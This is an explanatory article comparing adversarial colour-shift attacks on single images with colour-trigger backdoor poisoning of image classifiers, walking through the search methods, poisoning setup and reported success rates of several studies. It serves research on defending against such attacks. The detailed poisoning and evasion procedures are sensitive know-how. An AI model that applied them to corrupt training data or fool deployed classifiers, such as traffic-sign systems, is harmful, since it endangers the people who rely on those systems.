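# Adversarial colour shifts on single images and colour backdoors that work on any image: how the two threat models differ

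## What are the two attacks, and what is a colour shift?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An attacker can use a change of colour to make a classifier fail in either of two ways. The first is to search for a colour change that fools an ordinary classifier on one particular picture. The second is to corrupt the training examples so that a colour change fixed in advance produces the same wrong label on nearly any picture.

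The first attack starts with a photograph of a stop sign and a traffic-sign classifier that labels it correctly and has not been tampered with. The attacker tries different tints on the photograph until the classifier labels it "speed limit", while any driver would still see a stop sign. The result is an adversarial example, an altered input that a model gets wrong and a person gets right. The same tint may have no effect on a picture of another stop sign taken in different light, so the attacker has to search again for each photograph.

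The second attack starts before the classifier exists. The attacker picks one tint, applies it to a few per cent of the pictures in a training set, changes the labels of those pictures to "speed limit", and puts the set online. This is called data poisoning. A developer downloads the set and trains a classifier on it. The classifier labels the untinted stop sign correctly, so the developer's tests find nothing wrong. But the classifier now has a backdoor, and the tint is its trigger. When the photograph of the stop sign has that tint, the classifier labels it "speed limit", and it does the same for a tinted yield sign or no-entry sign.

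Jiang, Li and colleagues call the two attacks the colour space adversarial attack (CSAA) and the colour space backdoor attack (CSBA). *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) tests both on GTSRB, a German collection of traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. CSAA succeeds if the model gives the altered image any wrong label, while CSBA succeeds only if the model gives it the label the attacker chose. In its best colour space, each attack succeeded on more than 99% of the altered images.

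### What a classifier computes

A classifier for K classes turns an image x into K scores, z₁(x) to z_K(x), one for each class. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

Pᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / [exp(z₁(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x))]

The label, f(x), is the class with the highest probability. In an invented example, the scores for "stop", "speed limit" and "yield" are 4, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the label is "stop". If a tint changes the scores to 2.5, 3 and 1, the probabilities become 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, and the label changes to "speed limit". The attacker only needs to make another class more probable than "stop", even if the probability of "stop" remains substantial.

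The scores depend on the network's weights, which are its internal numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network gives high probability to the correct labels of the training images. During deployment, when people use the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed and new images arrive without labels. An attacker who only has access to an image at deployment can therefore change the image x, while an attacker who can alter the training data can change the network f.

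### Colour as three numbers

A computer usually stores a pixel as amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB). On a scale from 0 to 1, black is (0, 0, 0), white is (1, 1, 1), and (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) is a medium brown.

A colour shift adds the same three numbers to every pixel in the image. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor* (2023), the conference paper from which the journal article grew, write the shift as t = (t₁, t₂, t₃) and the new pixel as p′ = p + t. With t = (0.05, −0.03, 0.08), the brown pixel becomes

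(0.60, 0.40, 0.20) + (0.05, −0.03, 0.08) = (0.65, 0.37, 0.28)

which is a slightly pinker brown. Every other pixel also gains 0.05 of red, loses 0.03 of green and gains 0.08 of blue. In practice a program must pull any result below 0 or above 1 back into range, so very dark and very bright pixels can move less than the rest.

For any two pixels p and q, p′ − q′ = p − q, because the shift cancels. Except for pixels at the ends of the range, a colour shift therefore preserves the contrast between neighbours in the chosen colour space, and with it the outlines of the object. The attacker can change only three numbers, whatever the size of the image, whereas an adversarial attack that may alter each pixel separately can change 3,072 in a 32 × 32 image (32 × 32 × 3).

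A pixel's colour can be described by hue, saturation and value (HSV) instead of RGB. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, running from red at 0 through yellow, green and blue and back to red at 1. Saturation is colourfulness, with 0 for grey, and value is the largest of the three RGB amounts, a rough measure of brightness. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shift only hue and saturation because they reason that brightness carries the structure of the object. Hue wraps around, so a hue of 0.9 plus a shift of 0.2 gives 0.1. Saturation is clipped to the range 0 to 1, so 0.8 plus 0.3 gives 1. They apply the same shift to every pixel because choosing a random hue for each one would cover the image in visible noise.

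The choice of colour space matters, because a shift that is uniform in one space is generally not uniform in another. Here is the RGB shift from above, applied to three pixels and then expressed in HSV:

| Pixel | RGB before | RGB after | HSV before | HSV after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) | (0.65, 0.37, 0.28) | (0.083, 0.67, 0.60) | (0.041, 0.57, 0.65) |
| Blue | (0.30, 0.50, 0.80) | (0.35, 0.47, 0.88) | (0.600, 0.63, 0.80) | (0.629, 0.60, 0.88) |
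| Grey | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (0.55, 0.47, 0.58) | (no hue, 0, 0.50) | (0.788, 0.19, 0.58) |

The brown pixel's hue falls, the blue pixel's hue rises, and the grey pixel, which had no hue, turns faintly purple. By contrast, a shift of hue alone can turn the red face of a stop sign blue and leave the white letters white, because white has no saturation and so no hue to rotate.

The third colour space, LUV, has one number for lightness (L) and two for colour, with u running roughly from green to red and v roughly from blue to yellow. The International Commission on Illumination adopted it in 1976 as an attempt at perceptual uniformity, meaning that equal distances between colours should look roughly equal. In principle, a uniform shift in LUV therefore looks about equally strong on every part of a picture. Jiang and colleagues tested six colour spaces, reached the same conclusions in all of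 them, and present LUV only as an example.

### The two threat models

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, what they know, and what they can change and when. We write x ⊕ t for the image x after the shift t has been added to all its pixels in some colour space.

In the first threat model the classifier f is a clean model, one whose training data and weights nobody has tampered with. The attacker has a particular image x with true label y, which f classifies correctly, and looks for a shift t(x) such that

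f(x ⊕ t(x)) ≠ y

The shift is written t(x) because it depends on the image x. This version of the attack is untargeted. A targeted attack, which is harder, must produce a particular wrong class c, so that f(x ⊕ t(x)) = c.

As it stands, the condition is too easy to meet, since a shift that turns the whole picture black would satisfy it. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore also require that a person give the same answer for the altered image x* as for the original x. They write Ω for human vision and demand both Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and f(x*) ≠ f(x), where f is the model. Nobody can compute Ω, so their method favours small changes in saturation as a substitute, while Jiang and colleagues use numerical measures of similarity between images.

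The second threat model begins with a training set of N labelled images. The attacker fixes one shift t and a target class c, makes a number of poisoned examples (x ⊕ t, c), and puts them into the set. The share of poisoned examples is the poisoning rate, 5% in most of the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. The victim trains on the result and obtains a backdoored model f′. The attacker wants two things of it:

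f′(x) = y for ordinary images, about as often as a clean model would manage

f′(x ⊕ t) = c for almost every image x

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), turns these into the two standard measurements. Clean accuracy is the probability that f′(x) = y on test images, and attack success rate is the probability that f′(x ⊕ t) = c. Their formula for the success rate covers the whole test set, including images that already belong to class c, so with ten equally common classes, an accurate model that ignored the tint would still score about 10%. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by counting only images that the model *misclassifies* as c.

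An adversarial colour shift can be different for each image, whereas a colour backdoor uses a single shift that must work on all of them. This is much harder to achieve, and the attacker does it by replacing the clean model f with a backdoored model f′. A backdoor is not strictly necessary, however, because universal perturbations are single alterations that fool a clean model on most images.

In their 2023 paper, Jiang and colleagues distinguish their backdoor from three earlier adversarial attacks on colour. The earlier attacks target a clean model with a shift for "a given input image", which makes them image-specific. Their own attack puts a backdoor into the victim's model, and the shift then works on "any input image", which makes it image-agnostic. They also claim that the earlier attacks used gradients (derivatives that show how to change an image to raise the model's error), while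 theirs needs none. This is wrong for at least one of the three, because Hosseini and Poovendran drew their shifts at random, without gradients. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues run both attacks with the same gradient-free search, which removes this contrast. The attacks still differ in scenario, regardless of how the attacker finds the shift.

### Where they sit in the NIST taxonomy

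The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for such attacks, AI 100-2. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks first by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker modifies an input to a finished model, and poisoning happens during training. The colour space adversarial attack is a form of evasion, and the colour space backdoor attack is a form of backdoor poisoning. Both are integrity violations, which force a system to give wrong outputs, as opposed to attacks that put it out of service or extract private data. A colour shift fits the report's definition of a backdoor trigger, which includes transformations of the image as well as things inserted into it, such as a white square.

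A backdoor attack requires poisoning the training data and also applying the colour shift at test time, for example by tinting the stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data.

Their glossary also separates the timing of an attack from its reach. An attack is functional if the attacker optimises it for a set of data rather than for each data point. They apply the term to universal perturbations, which are a form of evasion, and to certain backdoor triggers. The colour backdoor is functional in this sense and the colour adversarial attack is not, but not every attack at deployment is image-specific.

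### Shape bias

Both attacks depend on people still seeing a stop sign. The usual justification is shape bias, the human tendency to name objects by their shape more than by their other features. Hosseini and Poovendran brought the idea into this line of work, citing a 1988 study of early word learning by Landau, Smith and Jones. In their introduction, they write that people naming new things weigh shape above features "such as size or texture", but they later describe the finding as a preference for shape over colour. Only the second description bears directly on a colour attack. Jiang and colleagues repeat it in the backdoor paper and cite Hosseini and Poovendran for it, so that paper's psychological premise is second-hand.

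The premise is still believable. People easily recognise stop signs in black-and-white photographs, and a uniform colour shift preserves outlines. The premise fails when colour defines the class, as with red and green traffic lights, because a large enough shift changes the right answer too. Shape bias also describes how people name objects, and a person may name the sign correctly and still find its colour strange.

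The argument also requires the classifier to respond to colour where a person would not. Hosseini and Poovendran expected a good model to recognise an object in unfamiliar colours, and they cite evidence that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also have a shape bias. Jiang and colleagues stress that networks learn colour as well as shape. They illustrate this with LIME, a technique that marks the regions of an image that contributed to a prediction. It marks only the object in an ordinary image, but the whole picture when the image is tinted. However, they used a backdoored model, which poisoned examples had trained to respond to the tint, so the illustration is weak evidence about clean models. This hardly matters for the backdoor attack, because the attacker can create the dependence on colour through the training data. An attacker who faces a clean model has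 to rely on whatever dependence on colour ordinary training has produced.

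## How does a colour change fool an unmodified classifier on one image?

Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way depend on colour enough that an attacker can fool them by choosing two numbers that set the colour change. Hosseini and Poovendran showed this in 2018 with a random search. Later attacks allowed more freedom, such as a different change for each colour or object in the picture. The success rate against the model under attack was above 90% from the start, and the extra freedom raised it by only a few percentage points. It had a larger effect on whether the attacker could choose which wrong label the model gave, and on whether a picture made to fool one model also fooled another.

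### One hue shift and one saturation shift

The 2018 attack works in HSV and leaves the value component, the rough measure of brightness, as it is. The attacker draws a hue shift δ_H and a saturation shift δ_S, adds them to every pixel, and looks at the label that the classifier gives. If the label is wrong, the search stops. Otherwise the attacker draws again, up to N = 1,000 times. On try number i, counting from 0, the two shifts come from these ranges:

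δ_H is uniform on [0, 1]

δ_S is uniform on [−i/N, i/N]

The hue can therefore land anywhere on the colour wheel from the first try, while the limit on the saturation shift rises gradually and is still only 0.1 after 100 failures. Large saturation shifts turn a picture grey or garish, so the search tries small ones first, although it may not find the smallest one that works. The attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker needs only the predicted label after each try and not the model's weights.

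Hosseini and Poovendran tested the search on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Their main victim was VGG16, a convolutional network, meaning a neural network that scans an image with small learned filters. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, so the search changed the label of about 94% of the pictures that VGG16 had classified correctly. More than 14% of pictures needed only one try, which changes only the hue because the saturation range then has no width. The success rate rose from 14% to 94% because the search could try up to 1,000 tints on each picture. A picture counts as correct only if VGG16 labels it correctly under every tint tried, so the 5.7% measures accuracy on the worst tint the search could find, and VGG16 is much more accurate on a typical oddly coloured picture.

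The attacker can adjust only two numbers, which gives little control over which wrong label the classifier chooses. The targeted version succeeded in 35.4% of attempts on CIFAR-10, so a search could push an average picture into about three of the nine wrong classes. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used the same method on ImageNet classifiers, which have 1,000 classes, and got a targeted success rate of only 1.2%. The untargeted attack worked better than the targeted one on large photographs. In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against four convolutional networks and raised their error rates from between 11% and 19% to between 78% and 93%.

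Hosseini and Poovendran also attacked a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to individual pixels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary images and 8.4% on colour-shifted ones. The size of the colour change explains much of this drop. A hue shift of one third turns a red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) into a green one (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), changing two of its components by 0.6. Training against pixel changes usually covers changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

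### A separate change for each colour

A uniform shift adds the same vector t to every pixel's colour p. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces a more general attack, ReColorAdv, which applies a single function f to every pixel, so that p′ = f(p). Pixels that share a colour before the attack still share one after it, but different colours can change in different ways. For example, f can lighten the reds in a picture while making the greens bluer. The uniform shift is the special case f(p) = p + t.

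Laidlaw and Feizi represent f as a three-dimensional grid over the colour space, with an output colour stored at each grid point, so that a computer can search for f by adjusting numbers. In LUV the grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 numbers in total. For a colour between grid points, the program blends the outputs at the eight surrounding corners. To keep the result plausible, the attack moves no component of a colour by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.1 in RGB). It also penalises changes that move neighbouring grid points in different directions, so that similar colours such as green and yellow-green change together.

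Random guessing would get nowhere with so many numbers, so the attack follows gradients. The quantity to increase is the margin, the lead of the best wrong class over the right one:

m(x) = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the right class)

In the invented stop sign example, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 give a margin of −2. The tint changes the scores to 2.5, 3 and 1, which raises the margin to +0.5, and a positive margin means a wrong label. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, so taken literally it would reward correct answers.) The gradient of the margin shows how to change each of the 49,152 numbers, and the program takes 300 small steps and keeps the best result. ReColorAdv is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the classifier's weights.

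The attack cut the accuracy of a ResNet-32, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0% in LUV and to 5.9% in RGB. Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that the attack is stronger in LUV, although the limits on how far colours could move also differed between the two spaces. When they tried more colour spaces in a separate test, accuracy fell to 4.4% in LUV and 2.1% in an approximate version of HSV. They favour LUV mainly for its appearance, since the attack produced bright green blotches in RGB. The attack was weaker when the three LUV components had to change independently, leaving 8.4% accuracy.

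ReColorAdv has thousands of times as many adjustable numbers as the 2018 attack, but it did less damage to a network with similar protection. ReColorAdv cut the accuracy of a ResNet-32 trained against small pixel changes from 84.8% to 50.6%, whereas the 2018 attack's free hue shifts cut the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network to 8.4%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that how far a colour may shift matters more than the number of ways it can shift.

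Laidlaw and Feizi also proved that, for grey images, combining uniform changes with pixel-by-pixel changes can produce results that neither can produce alone. Suppose that two pixels have brightness 0.50 and 0.80, and that the attacker may darken the whole image by up to 10% and also change each pixel by up to 0.03. Darkening by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives 0.48 and 0.72. Pixel changes alone cannot produce this result because the second pixel has moved by 0.08, and neither can uniform darkening, because the first pixel has kept 96% of its brightness and the second 90%.

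Adding colour changes to an attack that was already strong helped only modestly. The most resistant network tested, trained with a method called TRADES, had 84.4% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 59.2% under ReColorAdv alone. Small pixel changes combined with slight spatial distortion reduced its accuracy to 8.6%, and adding ReColorAdv reduced it to 5.7%.

### Recolouring by region

A single function from colour to colour changes a blue car and a sky of the same blue in the same way. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) avoids this by first running a segmentation model, a network that assigns every pixel to one of 150 kinds of region. It then works in Lab, a colour space similar to LUV, with a lightness component (L) and two colour components (a and b). It leaves L unchanged and shifts a and b by amounts that depend on the region.

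The attack leaves people's colours unchanged, shifts plants, water and sky only within ranges that look natural for them, and can give everything else any colour. On trial n of at most N, the attacker draws random shifts and multiplies them by n/N, so the changes start small and tend to grow. The attacker stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. Like the 2018 attack, this one is black-box, so it needs no gradients.

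On ImageNet, ColorFool fooled ResNet50 on 91.7% of pictures, ResNet18 on 93.4% and the older AlexNet on 99.5%. Leaving faces unchanged and keeping skies a plausible colour lowered these rates by at most about three percentage points, compared with a version that ignored the regions' natural colours. Shahin Shamsabadi and his co-authors also ran the attack 500 times on each of thirteen pictures. For a given picture, most runs ended in the same wrong class, even though the colours were random and the attacker did not choose the class.

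Bhattad and colleagues also wanted to control the label. Their attack, cAdv, uses a colourisation network that Zhang and colleagues had trained to add plausible colours to black-and-white photographs. The network takes the lightness of the picture, colour hints, and a mask marking the positions of the hints. The attacker starts with 50 hints copied from the original picture, then uses gradients passed back through the classifier and the colourisation network to adjust the hints and the mask until the classifier gives the target label with stable confidence. Because the colourisation network learned from real photographs, the new colours tend to stop at the edges of objects.

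An implausible colour, such as purple on a road, would give the attack away. Bhattad and colleagues therefore sort the picture's colours into eight clusters and measure how uncertain the colouriser is about each. Its uncertainty is low for roads, which tend to be grey, and higher for umbrellas, which can be almost any colour. They take the 50 hints from the four clusters with the least uncertainty, which keeps those colours close to the original while the attack changes the rest.

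This white-box attack succeeded in at least 99.7% of targeted attempts against ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG19, on pictures from ten ImageNet classes. The two-number shift succeeded in 1.2% in their tests. Against a known model, then, the richer search space mainly let the attacker choose the label.

Results from a cruder version of cAdv suggest why colour changes can fool a classifier. Bhattad and colleagues changed the weights of the colourisation network itself and supplied no hints, which left the colours unconstrained. Pictures altered to get the label "golf cart" took on a green tint, and most photographs of golf carts show them surrounded by green grass. In a picture of a car that the classifier came to label as a tench, a freshwater fish, the road turned blue. Bhattad and colleagues infer that classifiers associate particular colours with particular classes. They also noticed patches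 where the colour changed but the lightness did not. In natural photographs the two usually change together at edges, so the classifier's training images may not have included such patches. Both explanations are plausible, but they are based on a handful of pictures and neither was tested in a separate experiment.

### Pictures that fool a second model

An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights and can't send it hundreds of trial pictures can still attack it by transfer. The attacker makes a picture that fools a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker controls, and then sends that picture to the victim's model in the hope that it makes the same mistake.

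Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues used three networks to measure how often an attack on one network also fools another. The table gives the percentage of attacked ImageNet pictures that fooled the second network. The basic iterative method (BIM) is a standard gradient attack that changes each pixel slightly.

| Made against → tested on | Pixel changes (BIM) | Hue and saturation shift (2018) | ColorFool |
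|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 12.3 | 54.0 | 34.8 |
| ResNet50 → AlexNet | 8.7 | 76.9 | 59.2 |
| ResNet18 → ResNet50 | 14.3 | 42.2 | 22.3 |
| ResNet18 → AlexNet | 9.9 | 75.7 | 54.3 |
| AlexNet → ResNet50 | 8.8 | 35.9 | 11.4 |
| AlexNet → ResNet18 | 9.2 | 43.1 | 14.7 |

Both colour attacks transferred better than the pixel changes in every row. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that BIM fits its changes too closely to the parameters of one network, which a random choice of colours cannot do. The 2018 shift also transferred better than ColorFool throughout. They attribute this to its larger changes, which cover the whole picture, including the parts that ColorFool protects. Pictures that fool an accurate network such as ResNet50 often fool AlexNet, but the reverse is much rarer, probably because fooling the accurate network takes a larger change.

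The figures for cAdv are similar. Its images fooled a second network 18% to 31% of the time, while two pixel attacks in the same comparison did so 11% to 17% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues wanted to improve transfer between models. They thought earlier attacks transferred poorly because, to look natural, they kept colours close to the original or restricted changes to parts of the picture. Their attack, Natural Color Fool, makes large changes but takes the new colours from real photographs.

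They first built a library from a collection of labelled scenes, with 20 realistic colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of region. For a photograph of a car in front of a mountain, the attack picks one distribution for the car and one for the mountain and mixes them in proportion to the area that each occupies. The mixture is the target palette. It has an average colour μ_H and a covariance matrix Σ_H, a 3 × 3 table that describes how the three colour components vary together. The original picture has its own average μ and covariance Σ. The attack then recolours each pixel p by

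p′ = T(p − μ) + μ_H, where T Σ Tᵀ = Σ_H

The 3 × 3 matrix T stretches and rotates the cloud of colours so that its spread matches that of the target palette, and μ_H moves the cloud to its new centre. Many matrices satisfy the second equation, and Yuan and colleagues use the one given by optimal transport theory. The palette comes from separate regions, but one formula recolours the entire picture. If T left the spread of colours unchanged, the formula would shift every colour by μ_H − μ.

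The search runs entirely on the surrogate. It draws 50 palettes at random, keeps the one with the highest margin, then uses 15 gradient steps to adjust the entries of T, each by at most 0.2. It repeats this ten times from new random palettes and keeps the best picture. The attacker therefore needs white-box access to the surrogate, but only needs to be able to submit one picture to the victim.

Yuan and colleagues compared the colour attacks on the same 1,000 photographs. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, they found these error rates, in per cent:

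| Attack | ResNet-18 (the surrogate) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Hue and saturation shift (2018) | 93.4 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 17.3 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 9.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 32.8 |

Every attack did worse on DeiT-S, a vision transformer. It divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, so its design differs a good deal from the surrogate's.

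Success on the surrogate (first column) barely predicts success on the unseen networks. All five attacks fooled the surrogate on more than 92% of pictures, and the one that did so least often transferred best. The published success rates also include pictures that a network gets wrong without any attack (first row), so ColorFool's 9.2% on DeiT-S is a gain of 3.4 points. The oldest attack, which uses two random numbers per picture, beat ReColorAdv on two of the three unseen networks and ColorFool on all three.

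Natural Color Fool's success rate averaged 54.5% across all pairs of surrogate and unseen network, 15 to 33 points above the other attacks. Most of the advantage came from the library. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the full attack succeeded on 47.7% of pictures. Without the gradient adjustment and the ten restarts, it still succeeded on 33.0%. Without the library, the picture kept its original palette and the rate dropped to 14.2%, not far above the 7.5% of pictures that ResNet-50 misclassifies without any attack. This agrees with the earlier comparisons, in which the attacks that moved colours furthest also tended to transfer best.

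### A uniform shift guided by probabilities

CSAA, the colour space adversarial attack that Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, returns to a uniform shift t = (t₁, t₂, t₃) but replaces the random draws of 2018 with a guided search. The attacker cannot see the model's weights but can send it images and read the probability it gives each class. If a tint lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.84 to 0.60, the label stays the same, but the attacker knows the tint is worth developing.

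For a picture x with true label y, Jiang and colleagues measure the effectiveness of a shift by

E(t) = −P_y(x ⊕ t)

where P_y is the probability of the correct class, so a higher E means a better attack. In the stop sign example, the tint that lowers this probability from 0.84 to 0.35 raises E from −0.84 to −0.35. They then subtract a penalty when the tinted picture differs too much from the original on any of three measures of similarity:

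O(t) = E(t) − penalty

A shift within the similarity limits always ranks above one outside them. Among shifts within the limits, those with a higher O rank higher, and among shifts outside them, those with a smaller penalty rank higher.

E is a slightly indirect measure of success. The label stays correct while the probability of the correct class, P_y, is above one half. Below that, the label depends on how the remaining probability is divided, and with K classes a wrong label is certain only once P_y falls under 1/K. The margin that ReColorAdv and Natural Color Fool use changes sign exactly when the label changes. The two goals are still aligned in practice, because a shift that keeps lowering P_y must eventually change the label.

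To maximise O without gradients, Jiang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation. A particle is one candidate shift, that is, a point in a space with three dimensions, and it has a velocity, which is also three numbers. The search goes as follows:

1. Place 200 particles at random positions with random velocities.
2. Tint the picture with each particle's shift, send the results to the model, and compute O for each.
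3. Record the best position that each particle has visited so far (pbest) and the best that any particle has visited (gbest).
4. Give each particle a new velocity and move it:

   v ← 0.1v + 2r₁(pbest − p) + 2r₂(gbest − p)

   p ← p + v

Here p is the particle's position, and r₁ and r₂ are newly drawn random numbers between 0 and 1. The search then repeats from step 2 and, after 20 rounds, returns gbest as the shift for this picture.

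An invented particle shows the arithmetic. It stands at p = (0.10, 0.00, −0.04) with velocity v = (0.02, −0.01, 0.00). Its own best position is (0.08, 0.02, −0.04), and the best of the swarm is (0.02, 0.08, −0.10). If r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.25, the new velocity is

0.1 × (0.02, −0.01, 0.00) + 1 × (−0.02, 0.02, 0.00) + 0.5 × (−0.08, 0.08, −0.06) = (−0.058, 0.059, −0.030)

and the particle moves to (0.042, 0.059, −0.070), more than halfway towards the swarm's best shift. The old velocity hardly matters, because the factor of 0.1 removes nine tenths of it. The random numbers prevent the particles from all taking the same path, so the swarm continues to explore the area around its best find.

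The method suits this problem because there are only three numbers to search over. Twenty rounds of 200 particles give 4,000 trial pictures, about enough to cover a regular grid with 16 values for each number (16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096). The same number of trials would cover almost none of ReColorAdv's 49,152-dimensional space.

Jiang and colleagues ran CSAA in six colour spaces on four collections of pictures. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The victims were ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, VGG-16 for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-34 for the other two. The success rates, in per cent, were:

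| Pictures | RGB | LUV | Lab | HSV | XYZ | YCbCr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99.6 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

The colour space makes little difference. RGB came first on three of the four collections and HSV last on three, but every result was between 93% and 99.6%. HSV shifts may be at a disadvantage because grey pixels have no hue to rotate, though Jiang and colleagues do not offer an explanation.

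The reported success rate includes pictures that the model already mislabelled. This could inflate the rate most on CIFAR-100, where the unmodified model was wrong on 33% of test pictures, and on ImageNet, where it was wrong on 29%. On traffic signs it was wrong on fewer than 7%, so those errors can explain little of the 99.6% success rate.

An earlier black-box colour attack used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate shifts, combines the better ones and adds random mutations. Jiang and colleagues compared it with their own particle swarm method in RGB. The particle swarm succeeded more often on every dataset, by 97.6% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10, 98.1% to 93.7% on CIFAR-100, 99.6% to 97.2% on GTSRB and 96.5% to 94.0% on ImageNet, and took less time. These differences are small compared with the gap between either method and randomly chosen shifts, which succeeded on 59% to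 69% of pictures. Either algorithm can find a harmful tint for most pictures when it can use the classifier's probabilities to guide its search.

### Colour attacks beside diffusion attacks

Colour attacks are a type of unrestricted attack, which may change a picture a great deal as long as it looks natural and shows the same thing. Since about 2023, much of the work on unrestricted attacks has turned to diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) argue for this move in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, saying that attacks on colour or texture are limited by their reliance on a subjective choice of what to alter. A diffusion attack converts the photograph partway into noise and then interferes as the model restores it, so that colour, texture and fine detail can change together.

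*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides current attacks by the access they need. White-box attacks use the victim model's gradients, transfer attacks use a surrogate model, and query attacks use the victim's outputs, either labels alone (decision-based) or probabilities (score-based). Each category includes colour attacks. ReColorAdv and cAdv are white-box, Natural Color Fool is a transfer attack, the 2018 shift and ColorFool can run on labels alone, and CSAA is score-based.

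The attack that Chen, Cheng and their co-authors propose is also score-based, and it reads the same kind of output as CSAA. It takes a photograph back through the last 5 of 20 denoising steps and then restores it. At each stage it sends slightly altered versions to the victim to estimate which direction would help. If S(x) is the logarithm of the probability of the leading wrong class, their most effective method estimates the gradient as

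g = (1/q) Σₖ [S(x + ηuₖ) − S(x)] / η · uₖ

where x is now the diffusion model's internal representation of the picture, u₁ to u_q are random directions and η is a small step. A direction that raises the wrong class's probability gets a positive weight in the sum, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. The attack then moves every number in the representation a fixed distance up or down, according to the sign of g. A swarm of 200 particles can search a space of three dimensions, but this representation has thousands, and there an estimated gradient is more practical.

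Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested eleven ImageNet classifiers whose accuracy averaged 89.4% on unaltered pictures. Natural Color Fool lowered the average to 58.4%. Two transfer attacks that use diffusion models, DiffAttack and the 2023 attack of Chen, Li and colleagues, lowered it to 39.4% and 38.6%. The strongest transfer attack, APA-GC, lowered it to 17.7%. The new attack lowered it to 12.1% with at most 720 queries per picture, and to 6.1% when the attackers also steered the diffusion model towards the classifier's second-ranked label.

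Natural Color Fool led the 2022 comparison of colour attacks, but here it was the weakest of the transfer attacks, behind even two that make small pixel changes. Its results varied widely with the victim, leaving VGG-19 with 40.9% accuracy and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, with 77.6%. Most of the high success rates for colour attacks come from VGG, ResNet and other designs of that generation, so they may overstate how well colour changes work against newer classifiers. The comparison is not entirely even, because the new attack queries the victim and Natural Color Fool does not. It also includes no colour attack that uses queries, so it does not show how CSAA would perform against the same eleven models.

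## How does a colour shift become a trigger that works on any image?

An attacker who can add images to the training set needs only one fixed colour shift and one target class, because the victim's model learns to connect the two during training. The attacker doesn't have to search for a new shift for each image.

### How training links a tint to a label

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the labels in the training set. For a picture x with label y, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln P_y(x). It is 0 if the network is certain of the label and about 3 if it gives the label a probability of 0.05. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a comparison of more than 11,000 backdoored models, write the loss on a poisoned training set as the sum of two parts. For a colour shift t and a target class c, the sum is

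Σ −ln P_y(x) + Σ −ln P_c(x ⊕ t)

where the first part covers the ordinary pictures and the second the poisoned ones. The training program treats both kinds of picture alike and reduces the total.

Suppose that a training set contains 100 stop signs, and that the attacker has tinted five of them and labelled them "speed limit". A network that ignored the tint would have to give all 100 the same answer. Its best choice would be a probability of 0.95 for "stop" and 0.05 for "speed limit". The loss would then be 0.05 on each ordinary sign and 3.00 on each poisoned one, with an average of

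0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 ≈ 0.20

The five poisoned signs account for three quarters of this. A network that responds to the tint as well as the shape can give every sign its listed label with near certainty, which brings the loss close to 0. Training therefore pushes the weights towards responding to the tint.

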